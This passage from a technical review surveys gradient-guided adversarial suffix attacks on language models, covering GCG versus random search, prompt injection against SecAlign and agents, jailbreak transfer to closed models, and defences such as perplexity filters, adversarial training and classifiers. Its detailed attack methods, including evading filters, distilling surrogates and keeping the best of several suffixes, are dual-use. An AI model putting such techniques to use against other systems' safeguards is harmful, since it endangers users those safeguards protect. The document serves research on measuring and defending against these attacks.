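In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) ran the controlled test on prompt injection to find out why GCG almost never succeeds against SecAlign, a training method that teaches a model to ignore instructions hidden in the data it reads. Each of the 50 examples hid an instruction to print a particular word, and the search looked for a 20-token suffix that would make the model obey it. The guided search drew its token swaps from the gradient's shortlists, while the unguided search used equally long lists of random tokens.

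For each example, the researchers subtracted the unguided search's best loss from the guided search's best loss, so a negative difference favours the gradient. With the least averaging over repeated runs, the mean difference was 0.7 and the standard deviation across examples was 8.4. With the most averaging, over up to five runs per example, the mean was −0.2 and the standard deviation fell to 2.5, so the large differences in single runs were mostly due to chance.

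The experiment could still have missed a modest benefit. With 50 examples and a standard deviation of 2.5, the margin of error on the mean is about 0.7. The true difference could be zero or as large as −0.9, which would more than double the probability of the target word. SecAlign is also an unusual case because GCG rarely works against it, with or without help. Pandya and colleagues suspect that the usual loss gives poor guidance in this setting, and gradients may be more informative on a model that is easier to attack.

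Hofer and colleagues repeated the test on such a model, using both versions of the search with the same settings to attack a Qwen3-4B agent on messaging and office tasks. Injections found with random swaps succeeded about 33% of the time, and those found with the gradient about 25%. At least one of four separate searches succeeded on about 67% of the tasks with random swaps and 50% with the gradient. The researchers used only two of their four groups of tasks for this test, so the lead for random swaps may be due to chance, but the results show no sign that the gradient helped.

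*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) provides the closest comparison for jailbreaks. Its method, RAILS, changes the suffix at random, tests the results and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It needs only the model's logits, the raw scores from which software computes the output probabilities. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a budget of 250,000 loss queries each, the basic version of RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests (±4 percentage points) and GCG on 45% (±5).

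The paper's headline figures for the same model show a much larger gap, with 90.2% for RAILS and 43.9% for GCG. The RAILS figure is for the full version, which can submit up to 20 suffixes per request, and the GCG figure comes from an earlier study with a different budget. The full version's main additions are a loss that makes the search match the first target token before working on the next, and a selection step. That step records every suffix tested, picks 100 that combine low loss with variety, and generates the model's answers to see which suffixes work.

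With equal search budgets, the two additions raised success from 42% to 78%, even with a single submission per request. Most of the gain seems to come from the selection step, since removing the new loss from the full version lowered success only from 80% to 77%. GCG could use the same selection step, so these results don't show that random search is better than GCG. But checking the model's answers raised success far more than using the gradient did, and the gradient's three-point advantage was within the margin of error.

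### A random baseline that does no search

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* seems at first to show the opposite. It compares ordinary GCG, a version that predicts the gradient from the model's activations, and random suffixes. The table shows their success rates against two models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Model | Random suffix, no search | GCG with predicted gradient | GCG with exact gradient |
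|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 50.9% | 49.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.1% | 19.4% | 17.2% |

The random baseline draws one suffix for each request and submits it without measuring its loss. It uses neither the gradient nor loss queries, so the gap between 5.9% and 49.4% measures the value of the whole search, not just the gradient. According to a footnote in the paper, this baseline is not GCG with random proposals.

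The close match between predicted and exact gradients may mean that the predictions capture what is useful in the gradient. It may also mean that the choice of proposals hardly matters, in which case even a bad predictor would do as well as the exact gradient. Running GCG with random proposals on the same requests would help distinguish the two explanations.

Another experiment in the paper attacks the same models by moving the embeddings one step along the gradient, with no loss queries to correct mistakes. Replacing the real gradient with a predicted one cut the success rate from 24.5% to 11.6% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 12.6% to 6.8% on Qwen3-4B, but only from 18.6% to 15.4% on Llama-2. The predictions therefore seem noticeably worse than the real gradient, and GCG seems to work despite this because it tests the proposals. This evidence is only suggestive because the two attacks used separately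 trained predictors and different losses.

### Fourteen methods with equal compute

*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) gives the broadest comparison. It ran 14 search methods in one software framework on four open models with between 8 and 26 billion weights. Each method was run three times on the same 15 harmful requests for each model, and each run was limited to roughly the computation of one original GCG run. The paper ranked the methods by the lowest loss each reached, and this ranking closely matched one based on how harmful a judge model found the resulting answers.

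Five of the methods separate the roles of the gradient and the loss queries:

| Method | Uses the gradient to propose swaps | Uses loss queries to choose | Average rank among 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Yes | Yes | About 3 |
| MAC | Yes | Yes | About 3.5 |
| GCG | Yes | Yes | About 4.5 |
| RAL | No | Yes | About 5 |
| HotFlip | Yes | No | Last |

MAC is the GCG variant described earlier, and PAL is another, with small changes to how GCG samples swaps. PAL's inventors designed it to attack closed models with gradients from a similar open model, but Ben-Tov and Sharif gave it the target's own gradients. RAL is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient.

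Differences of at least 1.48 places were statistically significant. HotFlip, which uses the gradient but no loss queries, did significantly worse than every other method. It did much worse than RAL, which uses loss queries but no gradient. RAL did not differ significantly from GCG, the method that most safety tests use, so an attacker without gradients could match GCG.

PAL ranked about two places above RAL, which is the best evidence here that the gradient helps. The comparison doesn't isolate the gradient's effect, though, because RAL also tests only a quarter as many swaps per step. With a fixed amount of computation, RAL takes more steps but chooses from fewer swaps at each one, and it's unclear which method this favours. PAL and GCG both use the gradient, yet the gap between them was almost as large, so details of the sampling can matter about as much as the gradient.

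Using gradients did not guarantee a good result. The two continuous methods in the test, PEZ and GBDA, trailed most of the others, as did the beam searches, including BEAST. The beam searches stop once the suffix is complete, sometimes after using less than a tenth of the permitted computation.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also ran the 14 methods against four search models to make a passage rank highly, as in the HotFlip attacks on search systems described earlier. PAL, MAC and GCG were the top three methods, with average ranks of 2.31, 2.48 and 3.14. The overall order was very similar to that for jailbreaks.

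### Why the gradient's ranking is noisy

As the toy model in the HotFlip section showed, the straight-line estimate tends to get worse as the distance between the two tokens grows. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, argue that GCG's scoring rule aggravates this problem because it rewards long jumps. If a swap replaces token a with token b, the estimated fall in the loss is

−∇J · (e_b − e_a) = ‖∇J‖ × ‖e_b − e_a‖ × cos θ

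The double bars mean the length of a vector, and θ is the angle between the swap and the direction in which the loss falls fastest. The cosine of θ is 1 when the swap is in exactly that direction and 0 when it is at a right angle to it. The score multiplies this cosine by the length of the swap, so a long swap can outrank a shorter one in a better direction.

Suppose that moving a token's embedding by (x, y) changes the loss by −x + 0.15(x² + y²). The gradient at the starting point is (−1, 0), so the loss falls fastest as x increases. Two replacement tokens are available:

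| Change in embedding | Length | Cosine | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5.0 | 0.60 | −3 | +0.75 |
| (2, 0.5) | 2.1 | 0.97 | −2 | −1.36 |

GCG would rank the first token higher, although it makes the loss worse. The estimate leaves out the effect of moving 4 in the y direction because the loss is flat in that direction at the starting point, but over a longer distance the loss's curvature affects the result.

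To fix this, Xu and colleagues first shortlist tokens by cosine similarity, then favour those with a larger estimated fall in the loss. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this raised the success rate from 55% to 65% and cut the average number of steps from 687 to 620. The baseline was a version of GCG that used the same kind of random sampling, so the sampling itself does not explain the gain.

The result suggests that mixing direction and size causes some of the noise. Much of the noise probably remains, since the loss can also curve along the gradient. Changing the loss had a much larger effect than changing the ranking. When Xu and colleagues added a penalty for refusals and removed a target template that made the model admit its answer was harmful, the success rate rose to 100% and the average number of steps fell to 261.

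### When does the gradient help?

How much the gradient helps depends partly on the task. Gradients gave no clear advantage in the two prompt injection tests or in the equal-budget jailbreak test on Llama-2. They seem more useful when the attacker's goal is specific and the model responds to the input in a fairly simple way. In the translation study described earlier, the gradient greatly reduced the number of edits needed to remove one chosen word. GCG's lead over BEAST in the early layers of Gemma 2 fits this pattern, although neither that comparison nor the translation study isolates the gradient's effect as well as the prompt injection tests do.

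The gradient's contribution should also depend on the query budget. The three closest comparisons, by Pandya, Hofer, Nurlanov and their colleagues, allowed between about 200,000 and 260,000 loss queries per search. With that many, a random search can test many useless proposals. An attacker limited to a few thousand queries would have more need for a good shortlist, but none of the three comparisons covers that case.

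Ben-Tov and Sharif's results at smaller budgets only partly support this idea. PAL ranked first even with one-thirtieth of the full computation, but RAL, which uses no gradients, also did well. The beam searches moved up the ranking because they lower the loss quickly at first, though they still finished behind RAL.

The direct comparisons used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and the largest model in Ben-Tov and Sharif's test had 26 billion, so it is unknown whether the gradient's ranking is better or worse on the largest models than on smaller ones. Each loss query costs more on a larger model, so a shortlist that saves queries would save more money there.

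### Withholding gradients but showing probabilities

If a developer withholds gradients but lets users compute the exact loss, an attacker still has the more valuable of the two sources of information GCG uses. RAL and the basic version of RAILS need only the loss, and both performed about as well as GCG. For this type of attack, giving an attacker full output probabilities instead of only text probably helps them more than adding gradients afterwards.

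This applies only if the probabilities cover the attacker's target, and some interfaces report them for only a few of the most likely tokens. Early in a search, when the model is about to refuse, the first word of a compliant answer may not be among those tokens, and the attacker then cannot tell whether a swap has helped. Query limits would also be an obstacle, and a search with 250,000 queries on a hosted model is slow, expensive and easy to notice. An attacker who has downloaded the model can see the probability of every token and has no query limit.

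Ben-Tov and Sharif showed that an attack through a commercial interface can work without gradients. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small returns a list of numbers for each text, which is enough to measure how similar a passage is to a query. They used random search to write ten passages and added them to a collection of 8 million. For most new queries about Harry Potter, at least one of the ten appeared in the top ten results.

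Some attacks need even less access. Hofer and colleagues also tested TAP, in which one language model writes injections, reads the agent's responses and revises its wording. With GPT-5 as the writer, TAP succeeded on 44.6% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, compared with 23.0% for GCG, and took less than half as long per search. Handwritten prompts can also be effective. When Ben-Tov and Sharif placed their suffixes inside a published jailbreak template in a test on Gemma-3-12B, every suffix scored above 60% on average over 100 new requests. They attribute this mainly to the template.

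## Do suffixes found on one model work on another?

An attacker who cannot compute a closed model's gradients can run GCG on an open model and try the resulting suffixes on the closed one. If they work, withholding the closed model's gradients gives little protection. In 2023, suffixes found on small open chatbots worked on most of the commercial models that Zou and colleagues tried. Later studies found that suffixes transferred much less reliably. On closed models released in 2025, success rates ranged from 0% on GPT-5 to about 45% on a small Gemini model.

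### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues optimized two suffixes on Vicuna alone and a third on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open chatbot. They made a fourth by joining the three, then tried all four on 388 new harmful requests.

| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna only (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
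| Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of the four | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row counts a request as a success if at least one of the four suffixes worked, so it applies to an attacker willing to try all four. The standard was looser still for PaLM-2, a Google model, because the researchers generated eight answers per attempt and counted a success if any of them complied. The paper's text also gives different figures for the GPT models, reporting 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4 in one place and "up to 84%" for the two together in another.

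Joining the suffixes made the attack much more successful on GPT-3.5 but less successful on GPT-4, which often failed to understand the longer input and asked for clarification. One of the researchers also spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and got nearly all of them to work.

Running the search for longer eventually made transfer worse. In the run on Vicuna and Guanaco, success on the closed models rose during the first half, while the loss was falling quickly, then began to drop in the second half as the loss levelled off. Zou and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, in which the suffixes had begun to depend on quirks of the source models that other models do not share.

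Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) got better transfer in *Breadth Beats Depth* by splitting up the search. They replaced one 500-step run on Llama-2-7B-Chat with ten 30-step runs, then continued the four most promising for 50 steps each, keeping the total at 500. They picked the final suffix partly by how well it did on the hardest requests. Success on GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 43.3% to 80.5%. It also rose on Llama-2 itself, from 43.7% to 78.7%, so the method found better suffixes in general and did more than avoid overfitting.

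### Why a replication found less transfer

Meade and colleagues repeated the search on three combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models from the original study. They made three suffixes for each combination and tried them on 13 open models. Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average gain over sending the request alone was zero.

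These three models had all had preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Most of the models that were easier to attack had only learned to imitate example answers. But suffixes also failed on OpenChat-3.5, which had no preference training for safety.

Optimizing suffixes directly on preference-trained models did not help much. Suffixes optimized on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of only 4 percentage points, and suffixes did not transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2.

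Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap:

- Meade and colleagues used a more varied set of requests. Of the original AdvBench requests, 25 contained the word "bomb".
- They judged answers with Llama-Guard, a model that classifies text as harmful or harmless, instead of looking for refusal phrases.
- They tested six open models with preference training. The open models in the 2023 transfer tests included few of these, although Llama-2-7B-Chat was one.
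- They averaged over three suffixes and subtracted the success rate without a suffix. The highest 2023 figures count a success if any of several suffixes worked, and subtract nothing.

GCG runs vary so much that it matters a great deal whether a study reports the average or the best result. Meade and colleagues also reran part of the original study with the refusal-phrase check and without their more varied requests. Zou and colleagues had reported that a single suffix, found using Llama-2-7B-Chat's own gradients, succeeded on 84% of new requests to that model. In the rerun, the best of three new suffixes reached 59.7%, and the average was 38.0%. For Vicuna-7B, the original figure was 98%, while the best new suffix reached 93.3% and the average was 75.8%.

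The replication reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. As Meade and colleagues say, their results do not contradict the earlier ones. An attacker who makes several suffixes and keeps the best can break some other models, but a typical suffix fails on most models with preference training. GPT-3.5 also had preference training, so that training cannot fully explain the failures.

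### Distillation and similar representations

Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was an easy target because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and research on images had already shown that attacks transfer well between models related in this way. Zou and colleagues proposed distilling Claude and GPT-4 in a similar way to see whether transfer improved. They found that a suffix from Llama models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average transfer rate of the suffixes they compared. But that average covers several target models, so it does not show that resemblance to Claude explains the higher rate.

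In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran a test close to the one proposed, using open models. They trained a "student" model from one family on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixing in some of the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. Jailbreaks found with white-box attacks on the trained student worked better on the teacher than those found on the student before training. An attacker could train a student on a closed model's answers to harmless instructions in the same way, then compute gradients on the student. The largest teacher had 27 billion weights, so it is unclear how well this would work against the most capable models.

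The same researchers looked for a more general cause in how models represent text. They gave 10,000 harmless prompts to each of 20 open models and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations. Two models count as similar if these sets of neighbours overlap:

similarity = (neighbour pairs in both models) / (neighbour pairs in either model)

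For example, if a prompt has 100 neighbours in each of two models and 50 of them are shared, there are 150 different neighbours, and the similarity for that prompt is 50/150, or about 0.33. The measure uses no harmful prompts, so it does not depend on how the models refuse.

Angell and colleagues then tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model. Prompts that worked strongly on one model were more likely to work on another if the two models were similar. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. The prompts came from a fixed benchmark of 33 jailbreak strategies, so this is evidence about jailbreaks in general more than about GCG suffixes.

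Shared training data could produce such similarity without distillation. Zou and colleagues note that their suffixes also worked on models such as Google's Bard, which probably differed a lot from Vicuna in design and training. They suggest that some transfer may be normal among models trained on similar text.

### Pushing away from refusal

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models by running GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests. Their explanation of transfer relies on the refusal direction, which earlier researchers had found by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model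 refuse less.

If a is the activation for the request alone, a′ the activation with the suffix added, and v the refusal direction, the suffix's push is

push = a · v − a′ · v

Suppose v is (1, 0), the request alone gives an activation of (4, 1), and the request with the suffix gives (1, 3). The push is 4 − 1 = 3. The suffix also moves the activation by 2 at a right angle to v, which the researchers call the orthogonal shift.

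Push was the best predictor of whether a suffix would work on requests it was not made for. It had the largest effect on three of the four models and the second largest on Vicuna, where the request's own alignment with the refusal direction mattered more. With the other factors at their averages, raising the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on the Qwen model and about 3 on Llama 3.2. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, which was positive on some models and negative on others.

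Part of this result is close to true by definition, because a suffix that stops a model from refusing should also move its activations away from refusal. To test for a causal effect, Ball and colleagues added a reward for push to GCG's loss. On Llama 3.2, the share of request-suffix pairs that worked rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, then fell with stronger rewards. So push seems to matter, but optimizing for it directly gives only a small gain.

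Suffixes found on Llama 3.2, which was harder to attack, worked better on Qwen than suffixes found on Qwen did on Llama 3.2. Similarity between the models cannot explain this difference by itself, because it is the same in both directions. A suffix that overcomes a strong tendency to refuse in one model may be more than strong enough to overcome a weaker tendency in another.

### Closeness in meaning

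Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, proposed that a trigger works because the model represents it much like the text it is meant to produce. They examined the trigger that Wallace and colleagues had found for GPT-2. Its internal representation was closer to those of the racist target sentences and other racist text than to those of sentences on unrelated subjects. If models represent meanings in similar ways, such a trigger could work on several of them. This trigger also worked on another small model, OPT-350M.

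The evidence is weak. The comparison used only GPT-2, and the trigger names a racial group, so some closeness to text about race is unsurprising. Triggers for two other topics, vaccines and the flat-Earth theory, were also close to sentences with the opposite view and did not consistently produce the intended text. Word order also mattered, as only 6 of the 24 orderings of the racist trigger's words produced coherent racist text.

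Ball and colleagues found that similarity in meaning between two requests barely helped predict whether a suffix made for one would work on the other. This suggests that meaning plays a small part in the transfer of GCG suffixes between requests. It does not refute the proposal, because they compared requests with each other rather than triggers with their targets.

Suffixes that contain readable instructions, such as the one that told the model to begin with "Sure", might work on any model that follows instructions. Zou and colleagues noticed that readable phrases tended to appear more often when they searched on several requests and models at once.

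### From a released model to its fine-tuned versions

Many companies build products by fine-tuning an open model on their own data and keeping the result private. An attacker can search for suffixes on the original model and try them on the private one. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight open chat models and five fine-tuned versions of each, trained on general instructions, code or mathematics. The table gives average success rates on 100 AdvBench requests.

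| Original model | GCG with the fine-tuned model's gradients | GCG on the original only | New method on the original only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 67.2% |
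| Baichuan2-7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 85.6% |

With ordinary GCG, keeping the fine-tuned model private cut the attacker's success by 44% to 68%. A new method from Tan, Wen and colleagues more than made up for this loss. They fine-tuned the original model themselves on several tasks and recorded which jailbreaks still worked. They then trained a simple classifier to predict this from the original model's activations. For Llama-2-7B, the classifier was right about 75% of the time or more in the deeper layers, even for a fine-tuned version it had not seen. The attack makes random edits to a suffix and keeps the edits that make the activations look most like those of a jailbreak that still works after fine-tuning. It needs the original model's activations but no token gradients.

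The models in these experiments were fine-tuned on ordinary tasks. A company's model might resist transferred suffixes better if the company added its own safety training or started from a model whose weights nobody else had.

Transfer can also be substantial between models from one developer. Hofer and colleagues tried prompt injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B on larger Qwen3 models. Those that GCG had optimized across many tasks succeeded 47.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B, 36.0% on a 32-billion-weight model and 29.6% on one with 235 billion. The rate was 22.3% on a version of the largest model that reasons at length before answering.

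### Recent closed models

The same injections mostly failed outside the Qwen family. They succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. For jailbreaks, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) and Xiao and colleagues report tests of ordinary GCG suffixes on closed models.

| Target | Success rate | Study |
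|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 98.3% | *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.3% | Xiao and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.3% | *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 44.8% | Xiao and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.3% | *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* |

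The results depend heavily on the set-up, as the two very different figures for GPT-3.5 show, so small differences between rows mean little. The high figure for Gemini is hard to interpret without knowing how often it would have complied with the same requests without a suffix. Still, GPT-5 and the Claude models resisted these suffixes far better than GPT-3.5 did.

Stronger versions of the attack show a similar pattern. An improved suffix that Xu and colleagues found on Vicuna succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. Programs that generate many suffixes reached success rates of 98% and 99% on GPT-3.5 Turbo in *SALSA* when allowed 100 tries per request. One of these programs reached only 22% on GPT-4o, also with 100 tries, and its success depended heavily on which open models had supplied its training suffixes.

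No one appears to have published measurements of GCG transfer to the leading closed models of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The closest evidence is the GPT-5 results, but that model is more than a year old.

Even a rate of zero has limited meaning. Meade and colleagues point out that outsiders don't know what filters and hidden instructions surround a closed model, or whether its developer has patched it against known suffixes. Other attacks also sometimes worked on GPT-5. The method in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* succeeded on 18.7% of requests. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, the rewriting attack TAP succeeded on 4.7% of attempts, compared with under 1% for transferred GCG injections.

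A model that resists transferred suffixes may still be vulnerable to a search that uses its own gradients. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, ordinary GCG suffixes found on Llama-2 succeeded on only 5.8% of requests to Gemma-7B. When Tan, Wen and colleagues ran GCG directly on fine-tuned versions of Gemma-7B, it succeeded on 65.0%. The gap is large, though the requests differed and the fine-tuning may have weakened the model's refusals. If the closed models of 2026 are similar, withholding white-box access protects them more than the 2023 results suggested, although an attacker who can measure the loss may not need the gradient.

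## Can models be defended against gradient-guided search?

If a model could withstand searches that use its gradients, its developer could release those gradients at little risk. Developers have four main defences. They can reject text that looks machine-made, train the model on suffixes found by a search, train it against small changes to its embeddings or activations, or have a separate classifier check its inputs and outputs. All four can block many attacks, but none has been shown to stop a determined attacker who knows the defence and has the gradients.

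### Filters that reject improbable text

GCG's suffixes mostly look like gibberish, so a filter can catch them by measuring how improbable a text is. The usual measure is perplexity. The filter takes the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives each token, and averages over all n tokens:

log perplexity = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The filter rejects any request that scores above a threshold, but a short suffix can escape detection in a long request. Suppose 200 ordinary tokens each have a probability of 0.1 and 20 suffix tokens each have a probability of 0.0001. The average negative log probability (using natural logs) is 2.9 per token, close to the 2.3 of the ordinary text alone. A windowed filter scores short stretches separately, and a stretch inside the suffix scores 9.2.

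*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested both filters on five open chatbots. The plain filter caught at least 99% of GCG prompts on every model, and the windowed filter caught all of them. But the plain filter also rejected 6% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed one rejected 9%.

An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to GCG's loss, so that the search favours fluent suffixes. In 2023, nearly all of the resulting attacks passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Newer searches do better. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports that BEAST, which builds suffixes from likely tokens, got past the paper's perplexity filter on a random sample of texts. Handwritten jailbreaks are fluent too, so a perplexity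 filter is little use against them.

Jain and colleagues also tried rewriting requests instead of rejecting them. When ChatGPT paraphrased each request before Vicuna received it, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no suffix. The quality of answers to ordinary instructions fell by roughly 10%. Splitting the request into smaller tokens reduced that quality less, but GCG still succeeded 52% of the time.

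Paraphrasing the prompt works as a defense only if the paraphraser drops the adversarial suffix. An attacker with the paraphraser's gradients can search for text that makes it repeat the suffix. Jain and colleagues did this with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the paraphraser, and the model returned all ten adversarial tokens intact.

### Training on found suffixes

Adversarial training tries to remove the weakness by teaching the model to respond correctly to attacks. After training on HotFlip's edits, more than two-thirds of attacks still succeeded. Training on GCG's attacks takes far more computation, because finding one suffix can take hundreds of thousands of loss queries. Jain and colleagues avoided this computation by training on harmful requests written by people, but this made almost no difference, and GCG still succeeded 95% of the time.

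Howe and colleagues trained on GCG suffixes, using classifiers for tasks such as spam detection, where it is easy to tell whether an attack has worked. In each round they attacked 200 examples, added them to a pool, and trained the classifier on a mix of attacked and ordinary texts. Five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary text usually held steady or improved.

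The protection also worked against BEAST, but it depended on where the attacker put the tokens. Larger models kept most of their protection when the tokens were near the end of the text instead of at the very end, but no model was reliably protected when the tokens were at the start.

Attackers can also search for longer. Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time on the spam task. At every model size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much computation to maintain that success rate. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage, but the largest model they trained this way had only about 12 billion weights.

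### Training against changes to embeddings and activations

A cheaper approach is to attack the embeddings directly, as an image attack does with pixels. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, set out the method as two nested problems. For a harmful request x with embeddings E(x), the attack looks for the change δ that makes a harmful answer y most likely:

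δ* = argmax log p(y | E(x) + δ), with the change at each token no longer than ε

Training then adjusts the model's weights to make a safe answer ỹ more likely than y despite that change, by minimising

log p(y | E(x) + δ*) − log p(ỹ | E(x) + δ*)

Another term in the training objective rewards normal answers to harmless requests, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The attack needs only a few steps along the gradient, and it shortens the change whenever the change's size exceeds ε.

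In the film-review example, "good" is (2, 1) and the gradient is (−0.5, 0.2). If ε is 0.5, the attack moves "good" to about (1.54, 1.19), and the classifier learns to keep the label "positive" at that point. No token has that embedding, and the token nearest to "good" is "fine", which is twice as far away as ε allows, so it is not obvious why this training should help against token swaps.

Fu and Wang offer a partial explanation. For a simplified transformer that solves regression problems, they prove an upper limit on the error a suffix attack can cause, and this limit falls as ε grows. Real chatbots are much more complicated, so the proof makes the benefit plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

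Activation-level training works the same way but changes the activations at a layer inside the model. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the approaches on models that classify film reviews. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | GCG success | Random-suffix success | Trillions of operations per training step |
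|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98% | 97% | 93% | – |
| Found suffixes | 100% | 58% | 8% | 3,750 |
| Embedding-level | 98% | 8% | 1% | 185 |
| Activation-level | 95% | 2% | 0% | 167 |
| Cheaper activation-level | 98% | 15% | 5% | 140 |

Training on found suffixes took about 20 times as much compute per step as embedding-level training and gave much less protection, although He and colleagues note that more rounds might have improved it. The gap in protection was smaller on other models, and on Qwen2.5-3B, GCG succeeded 35% of the time after either kind of training.

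Chatbots are harder to protect than classifiers because they can also learn to refuse too much. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) modifies embedding-level training to concentrate on the hardest examples. It weights each example in proportion to exp(L/τ), where L is the example's loss and τ controls how strongly hard examples dominate. With τ = 1, two examples with losses of 1 and 3 get weights of 12% and 88% instead of 50% each.

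On Mistral-7B, this defense cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 10.0% to about 5.6%. On Llama-3-8B, one version cut attack success to 0%, but the model then gave acceptable answers to only 65% of simple harmless queries. Another version cut attack success from 6.25% to 4.5% with little loss of usefulness. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

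A low GCG success rate can also hide other weaknesses. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests, trying five attacks on each. The third column below counts a request as broken if any of the five attacks worked. The last column comes from XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

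| Defence | GCG success | Any of five attacks | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Embedding-level training | 4% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Activation-level training | 9% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 94% | 67.2% |
| Embedding changes plus GCG suffixes | 4% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 8% | 36% | 46.4% |

Circuit breakers train a model to redirect its activations towards refusal when they represent harmful content. The training data for the circuit-breaker models included XSTest, so their high score on it is not comparable with the others.

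The strongest attack uses no gradients from the target. It gives a text-generating diffusion model a harmful answer and has it fill in requests that could plausibly have led to that answer. Hu and colleagues generated 1,600 such requests for training and also applied embedding-level changes. This cut the attacks' combined success rate to 36% on Llama-3-8B and 18% on Qwen2.5-14B. But they trained against the kind of attack that proved strongest in the test, so a new kind might succeed more often. Scores on general knowledge barely changed, so the main drawback was extra refusals.

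Models that score text can become more robust with little loss of ordinary accuracy. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during its training, on a mix of HotFlip edits, embedding changes, random typos and inserted sentences. HotFlip's success rate fell from 95.3% to 64.7%, while accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell only from 63.3% to 62.9%. But an attack that used no gradients and took its word swaps from another language model still succeeded 97% of the time. Training on only HotFlip edits or only embedding changes also gave little protection against inserted sentences.

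### Separate classifiers

A developer can also leave the chatbot unchanged and use another model to monitor the conversation. This defense assumes that an attacker will struggle to fool both models with the same text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, which raised the refusal rate on a sample of real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the chatbot.

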